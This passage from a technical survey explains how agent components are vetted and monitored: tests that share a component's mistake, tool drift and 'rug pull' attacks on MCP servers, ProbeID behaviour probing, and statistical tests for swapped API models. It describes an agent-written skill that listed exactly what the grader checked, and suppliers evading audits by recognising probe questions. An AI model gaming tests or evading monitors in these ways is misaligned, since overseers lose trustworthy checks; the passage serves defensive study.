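Tao and colleagues address the same problem by checking why the score changed as well as the score itself. The optimizing agent has to state in advance which failure an edit should fix and what result would disprove that prediction. The reviewer rejects an edit if the agent never loaded the revised skill, because any gain must then be luck.

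The optimizer's original instructions let it select an edit that only tied with the previous version if the edit addressed a known failure. While improving these instructions, the optimizer found that it had accepted two edits in a row even though the same check was still failing. It added a rule that a tied edit must show progress on the known failure in an actual run. It then selected 54% of tied edits, down from 83%.

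Such repairs depend on knowing where a run failed. In the 3D task, all 60 individual parts passed their checks, but a file that combined several parts did not. The optimizer could therefore focus on how the program grouped and positioned parts rather than on how it exported single ones. It added a script for this, and the agent went from failing every test run to passing all five. ContractSkill's assertions, described earlier, similarly show where skills that operate websites fail.

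### When the tests repeat the component's mistake

All these admission tests rely on the assumption that a component works if it passes its tests. This assumption is weakest when the same model writes the component and its tests. Suppose the agent believes that the shop's listed prices include tax, when in fact the shop adds tax at checkout. It writes `refund_damaged_item` to refund the listed price, then writes a test that expects a refund of 2,500 cents for a lamp listed at 2,500. The test passes, but a real customer who paid 3,000 cents with tax gets back 500 too little. The contract of `issue_refund` doesn't catch the error either, because it permits any refund up to the amount paid.

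Writing more tests doesn't solve the problem. Let w be the share of new components that are wrong, and c the share of those whose mistake also appears in the tests. Even if the tests catch every other mistake, the share of wrong components among those that pass is

cw / (1 − w + cw).

If one component in ten is wrong and the tests share half of the mistakes, about 5% of components will be wrong and still pass. A hundred more tests based on the same belief about tax wouldn't lower that figure. Coverage and mutation scores don't reveal the problem, because neither shows whether the expected results are right.

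It is hard to say how large c is for agents' own libraries. The nearest measurement is the earlier experiment in which tests generated from faulty code caught fewer faults. In that experiment, the model read code that already contained the mistake. An agent that misunderstands the task could make the same mistake in its code and its tests, even if it writes the tests without seeing the code.

Bek and colleagues show how checks can share an error. They had GPT-4.1 manage a portfolio in nine steps, starting with a client's written limits. At the first step, the agent converted these limits into a form that later steps didn't fully recognize, so several limits disappeared. The monitoring step then compared the portfolio with the reduced list and found no violations. In 33 runs, the monitoring and risk checks all received perfect scores, but no portfolio met the client's actual limits. When each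 step received correct inputs, all 33 portfolios met them. The study tested one model with one set of limits, and the optimization tool couldn't express some of those limits anyway, so the result doesn't show how common such failures are.

The final check found the violations because it used the client's original limits instead of the agent's version of them. The shop can do the same by taking expected refunds from a source the agent didn't produce, such as payment records or an accountant's calculations. For the tax mistake, a single past refund of 3,000 cents would make the test fail.

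Test suites can lose this independence over time. ACES can update a task's reference answer with the agent's answer if it fits the author's stated intent, and can turn the agent's recorded steps into expected behaviours. Kevin and colleagues report that scores then vary less from run to run, but this would also happen if the reference had copied the agent's habits, including the bad ones. The system never overwrites the author's instructions, so an author who writes down the important requirements has some protection.

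Hidden tasks also prevent an agent from fitting its component to the test, provided they are properly hidden. In SkillsBench, the best result for a self-written skill came from an agent that wrote the skill in the environment where the solution would be graded. The skill listed the exact page elements that the checker inspected and the order in which to fix them. The next agent passed every time, while agents with the human-written skill, which contained only general guidance, failed every time. Li and colleagues classify this success as a leak.

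For its own library, the shop could have an accountant work out the correct refund for 50 past cases and store the cases and answers where no agent can read them. The framework would run each new component on these cases and tell the agent only whether the component was accepted. Each result would still reveal a little, and an agent that submits enough versions will eventually pass by luck, so the accountant would have to replace the cases from time to time.

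## Components that change after they are approved

Suppose the shop has tested a supplier's `issue_refund`, checked it against the contract and connected it to the agent. Two months later, the supplier rewrites the tool. The agent now calls the new version, which the shop has not tested.

Drift is any change in a component's text or behaviour after its admission to an agent's library or registry. Let D₀ and f₀ be the component's definition and behaviour at admission, and D and f what the agent gets now. The component has drifted if

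D ≠ D₀ or f ≠ f₀.

The shop can read D, which the server sends to every client, but it has to infer f from what the tool does. Drift isn't always harmful, since the new version may fix a bug or meet the classical conditions for replacing the old one.

### Four kinds of change

The supplier can rewrite the tool's description, or change the code and leave the description alone. The payment provider behind the tool can start deducting a fee from each refund, even if the tool's code stays the same. If the component is a language model the shop rents, the host can replace the model and keep the same name.

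Operators have three common protections. A version pin is an instruction to install one exact version and never a newer one. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any character of a text or file changes. A signature shows that the holder of a certain key approved a file and that nobody has altered it since.

| What changes | Version pin | Hash of the definition | Signature on the package |
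|---|---|---|---|
| The description | Prevents the change in an installed package | Detects it | Detects it unless the publisher signed the new text |
| The code, under the same description | Prevents it in the package, but not always in the libraries it uses | No | Detects it unless the publisher signed the new code |
| An outside service, under the same code | No | No | No |
| The model behind a rented component | No | No | No |

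A version pin works only for software that the shop installs itself. If `issue_refund` runs on the supplier's server, the supplier decides which version handles each call. A dated model name isn't a reliable pin either. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that the configuration behind such a name can change while the provider still considers it the same model.

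*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes the "rug pull", in which a server behaves well until people trust it and then changes. According to the catalogue, MCP clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes. Developers can now add such an alert themselves. For example, Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit cited by Chen and colleagues, hashes each tool's title, description and input schema and reports any changes. Servers can also announce changes to their tools, but a dishonest supplier won't. Developers should compute the hash from the list their agent receives, because a server may show different tools depending on the credentials used.

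### How often registry entries change

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) compared 120 snapshots of the official MCP registry taken over 89 days ending in late July. The descriptions of 3.3% of servers changed within 30 days, and those of 6.9% changed within 89 days. For changes to any part of a server's entry, the figures were 11.9% and 19.1%. The 89-day figures are less certain because they depend on servers from the early, much smaller registry. About three-quarters of the servers never changed, and the 5% that changed most accounted for 61% of all changes.

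This concentration makes it easy to overestimate drift. On a typical day, 1.465% of entries changed. If the changes fell on servers at random, the share that had changed after 30 days would be

1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ ≈ 36%.

The measured share is only a third of that, because the same busy servers change repeatedly.

Bharti found that rechecking only the servers that change most often works poorly for descriptions. Rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past description changes caught only about a fifth of the known servers that rewrote theirs next. Few servers had changed their descriptions before, and the ranking couldn't include servers that joined later. Bharti instead recommends rechecking everything at regular intervals and rechecking a description whenever its hash changes, which happens about 39 times a day across the registry.

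Bharti runs a commercial scanner, and 747 of its 18,543 stored verdicts (4%) were also out of date because they referred to descriptions that servers no longer published. About half were already out of date when the scanner issued them, because it had read an old copy of the registry. Others can recompute the drift figures from published data, but not these counts.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the 8,900 servers in the August registry that had published more than one version. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network address, and 40.6% had changed meaning or destination while keeping the same identifier. The 40.6% figure counts every rewritten description as a change of meaning. Since 36.4% of the servers had rewritten theirs, many of these changes may only be better wording.

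These percentages are higher than Bharti's partly because they exclude servers with a single version and cover up to eleven months. The servers with rewritten descriptions make up 15% of the whole registry.

A smaller group of 370 servers (4.2%) matters more for security. These servers kept the same registry name but moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Kraishan recommends that clients store the host and the package's hash at first use and tell the user if either changes.

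Both studies measured the registry's description of a server, which has at most 100 characters and isn't the text the model uses to choose tools. The registry doesn't version tool definitions. None of the 72,606 version records that Kraishan collected contained a tool definition, so a supplier could rewrite the description of `issue_refund` without leaving a trace in the registry. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from successive versions of servers, examined the tools themselves. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%.

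### Comparing a tool's answers with its earlier ones

To detect a change in a tool's behaviour when its definition stays the same, the shop has to check what the tool does. Chen and colleagues' ProbeID sends a tool some of the inputs it received at admission and compares the new answers with the original ones. For example, if the agent uses a delivery company's tool, `return_postage(weight, country)`, to find out how much postage to refund, ProbeID would resend some of the weights and countries used at admission and check whether the tool still returns the same amounts.

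1. At admission, ProbeID generates valid inputs, called probes, from the tool's schema. These might include the lightest and heaviest parcels and each permitted country. It calls the tool with them and stores the answers, leaving out fields that normally vary, such as timestamps.
2. Later, it draws a secret random sample of the stored probes and sends them to the tool. If several tools claim to be the original, it sends the same sample to each.
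3. For each probe, it measures the distance between the new answer and the stored one, from 0 for identical answers to 1 for completely different ones. The average over the sample is the tool's distance from the reference.
4. It accepts the nearest tool if its distance is below a threshold and the next nearest is clearly further away. Otherwise it abstains, and someone has to investigate. If there is only one candidate, only the threshold applies.

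If the delivery company changes its prices for heavy parcels, and 10 of 50 answers are now completely different, the tool's distance is 0.2.

The sample has to be secret because a dishonest supplier who knew the probes could answer them correctly and change everything else. Adding probes to a fixed, known set wouldn't help.

In the earlier test with eight altered copies next to each original, ProbeID found the original in 95.6% of cases. In the other cases, at least one copy gave the same answers as the original on every available probe. Simply counting the answers that differed worked equally well.

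### How many probes are enough

Chen and colleagues prove that the nearest tool is a correct one with probability at least 1 − δ if

m > (2/γ²) · ln(2(n + k)/δ).

- m is the number of probes.
- n is the number of tools originally in the registry, and k is the number of impostors added later, so there are at most n + k candidates.
- δ is the acceptable probability of a wrong choice.
- γ is the margin. Every wrong tool's expected distance from the reference must exceed the right tool's by at least γ.
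- ln is the natural logarithm.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its expected value. For one candidate, the probability of an error of ε or more is at most 2e^(−2mε²). The probability that at least one candidate has such an error is at most n + k times that bound. If every error is below γ/2, the right tool has the smallest measured distance. Setting ε = γ/2 and requiring the bound for all candidates to be below δ gives the formula.

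For ten candidates and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln 400 ≈ 5.99. A margin of 0.5 requires 48 probes, and a margin of 0.1 requires 1,199. The number of candidates matters much less. Raising it to 100 increases the number of probes for a margin of 0.5 from 48 to 67, although each candidate has to answer all 67.

These numbers apply when ProbeID must choose the nearest tool. If it may abstain, as in step 4, the proof needs four times as many probes (192 at a margin of 0.5) to guarantee that it accepts the right tool. The result also assumes that the right tool is among the candidates, that the probes are a random sample, and that the stored answers came from a trustworthy tool. If the tool was already faulty at admission, ProbeID will confirm only that its behavior hasn't changed.

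Usually the shop has just one server and wants to know whether it has changed. For a tool that always gives the same answer to the same input, ProbeID then sets the threshold at

√(ln(2/δ) / 2m).

With δ = 0.05, this is 0.06 for 512 probes but 0.51 for seven, so a tool with only seven probes could get three completely wrong and still pass. Small changes are hard to detect even with many probes. When Chen and colleagues altered one answer in twenty, 14 of 22 locally run tools passed. For tools whose answers never vary, the shop can reject any difference. Even then, 48 random probes have only a 38% chance of detecting a change that affects one input in a hundred.

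### Changes in real tools

Chen and colleagues also followed 59 tools from 16 published servers. They pinned each server's version and repeated the same probes eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their answers despite the pins.

Three were weather tools whose content had been updated legitimately. For a tool that recommends Amazon cloud documentation, the distance rose from 0.10 to 1.00 within 55 days, although its recorded version did not change. The other three changed after a reinstall. Their development kit accepted a range of versions of a validation library, so the reinstall installed a newer version that worded its error messages differently. To prevent this, the shop would have to pin the libraries as well as the server.

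None of the seven changes appears malicious, and the weather tools show that a different answer can still be correct. ProbeID also rejects useful updates that change a tool's answers, and someone then has to review the new version and record new reference answers.

In the earlier experiment with an agent, ProbeID reduced the number of corrupted tasks from 15 of 16 to 9. The number of corrupted calls fell from 93 of 1,476 to 20 of 1,159, and ProbeID blocked another 102. It blocked no calls when the tools were unaltered.

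All the remaining corruption came from two tools whose changes no stored probe could expose. One works with tensors (grids of numbers) that the agent has to create first. The probes referred to a tensor that didn't exist, so they never reached the altered calculation. The other tool converts values in batches. ProbeID could generate only seven different probes from its schema, and none revealed the change. Both tools had a distance of exactly zero, so they always passed. Taking more samples from the same stored probes wouldn't have helped, but a tester who knew the tools could have written better probes.

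### Tools that can't safely be probed

ProbeID can't simply replay old calls to `issue_refund`, because each one might pay a customer. Chen and colleagues restrict probes to calls that only read data or that run in a sandbox, an isolated copy where changes do no harm. The sandbox must also start from the same state each time. They tested this with a counter that rises with each call. Even the genuine counter never matched its stored answers in a shared session, but it matched every time when each test had a fresh sandbox.

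The shop could ask the supplier for a test environment with invented orders, record refunds there at admission, and repeat them every week. This detects changes in the test environment, but the supplier may run different code for real payments.

A test request that the tool should reject can still pay out real money. For example, if the supplier has removed the check for earlier refunds, the tool will refund an order that has already been fully refunded. The shop should therefore test with its own order, paid for with its own card, and request a refund of only one cent. It can also buy a cheap item from itself every week, refund part of the price and look for the money on its bank statement.

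The bank statement matters because ProbeID compares only the responses it receives. The two-line refund tool that never pays would pass because its answers would match its earlier ones. A tool that starts sending customers' addresses to an analytics company would also pass, as long as its answers stayed the same.

For real refunds, the shop still has to compare its ledger with the payment provider's records, which reveals a wrong payment only after it has been made. To limit the loss, the shop can lower the maximum refund after any announced change and raise it again once enough payments have matched.

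### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

Many learned components run on someone else's computers, and the shop uses them through an API. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so one changed answer doesn't show that the model has changed. The shop has to compare the distribution of answers at admission, P, with the current distribution, Q.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test. The test starts from the assumption that P = Q and rejects it if the two sets of answers differ too much. To measure the difference, they count how many positions in two answers to the same prompt contain the same token, and use this count as the similarity s. Then they compute

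difference = (average s among old answers) + (average s among new answers) − 2 × (average s between old and new).

If the model hasn't changed, old and new answers are about as similar to each other as answers within each set are, so the result is close to zero. To see how large a result chance could produce, the tester can pool the two sets, then repeatedly split the pool at random and recompute the result. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give a result at least as large as the original, the tester rejects P = Q at the 5% level.

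With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model in a median of 77.4% of trials. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models, though those endpoints may have changed since. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three unofficial resellers and found that at one of them, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave measurably different answers from the official ones.

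Newer tests use much shorter answers. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, have a model choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models have favourite choices, and these differ from one model to another. Suppose the shop's model picked A 40 times and B 10 times at admission, and now picks each 25 times. If nothing had changed, the best estimate for both rounds would be 32.5 As and 17.5 Bs. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared deviations, each divided by the expected count:

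2 × 7.5²/32.5 + 2 × 7.5²/17.5 ≈ 9.9.

If the model were the same, a value this large would occur only about 0.17% of the time. This probability is the p-value.

Miao and colleagues use five such questions and combine their p-values with a formula that gives most weight to the smallest. If the four larger p-values were 50%, the combined one would be about 0.8%, which is still strong evidence of a change. They store 1,000 reference answers per question and collect 50 new ones for each audit.

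Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. For the four models whose costs they analysed, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct, and an audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048. That percentage averages over 15 substitutes and only one honest case, so it can be high even when false alarms are fairly common. At the 5% significance level they used, a shop that tested an unchanged model every week would expect two or three false alarms a year. It could use a stricter level or collect new answers before acting on an alarm.

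A positive result also doesn't show what changed. Miao and colleagues kept the same model but altered its instructions or the settings that control how it picks words. Asking DeepSeek's model for direct answers or a different format led to rejection in at least 99% of audits, while Claude usually passed after minor changes. As *Ventor-QTest* (2026) notes, text alone can't prove which part of a service changed or whether anyone intended it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) deliberately doesn't distinguish between causes, because any of them can affect an application. The shop can take the same view, since new instructions may affect its refunds as much as a new model would.

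A negative result is weaker evidence, because a provider that recognises the five questions can send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Questions that look like ordinary requests make this harder. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that uses natural prompts, with one answer to each. A provider might also send only some requests to a cheaper model. In simulations, Miao and colleagues estimated this share with a typical error of about 6 percentage points when half the requests went to another model and each question had 50 answers. They have not yet tried this on live services.

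A change that affects which letter a model picks most often will often affect how it handles refunds too, even though the tasks are unrelated. Gao and colleagues trained a model further on computer code and could then detect the change in its continuations of Wikipedia articles more than half the time. The size of the difference was only a moderate guide to how much a model's accuracy had changed. When an audit raises an alarm, the shop can run the non-inferiority test on its own refund tasks, using the success rate it measured at admission as the baseline.
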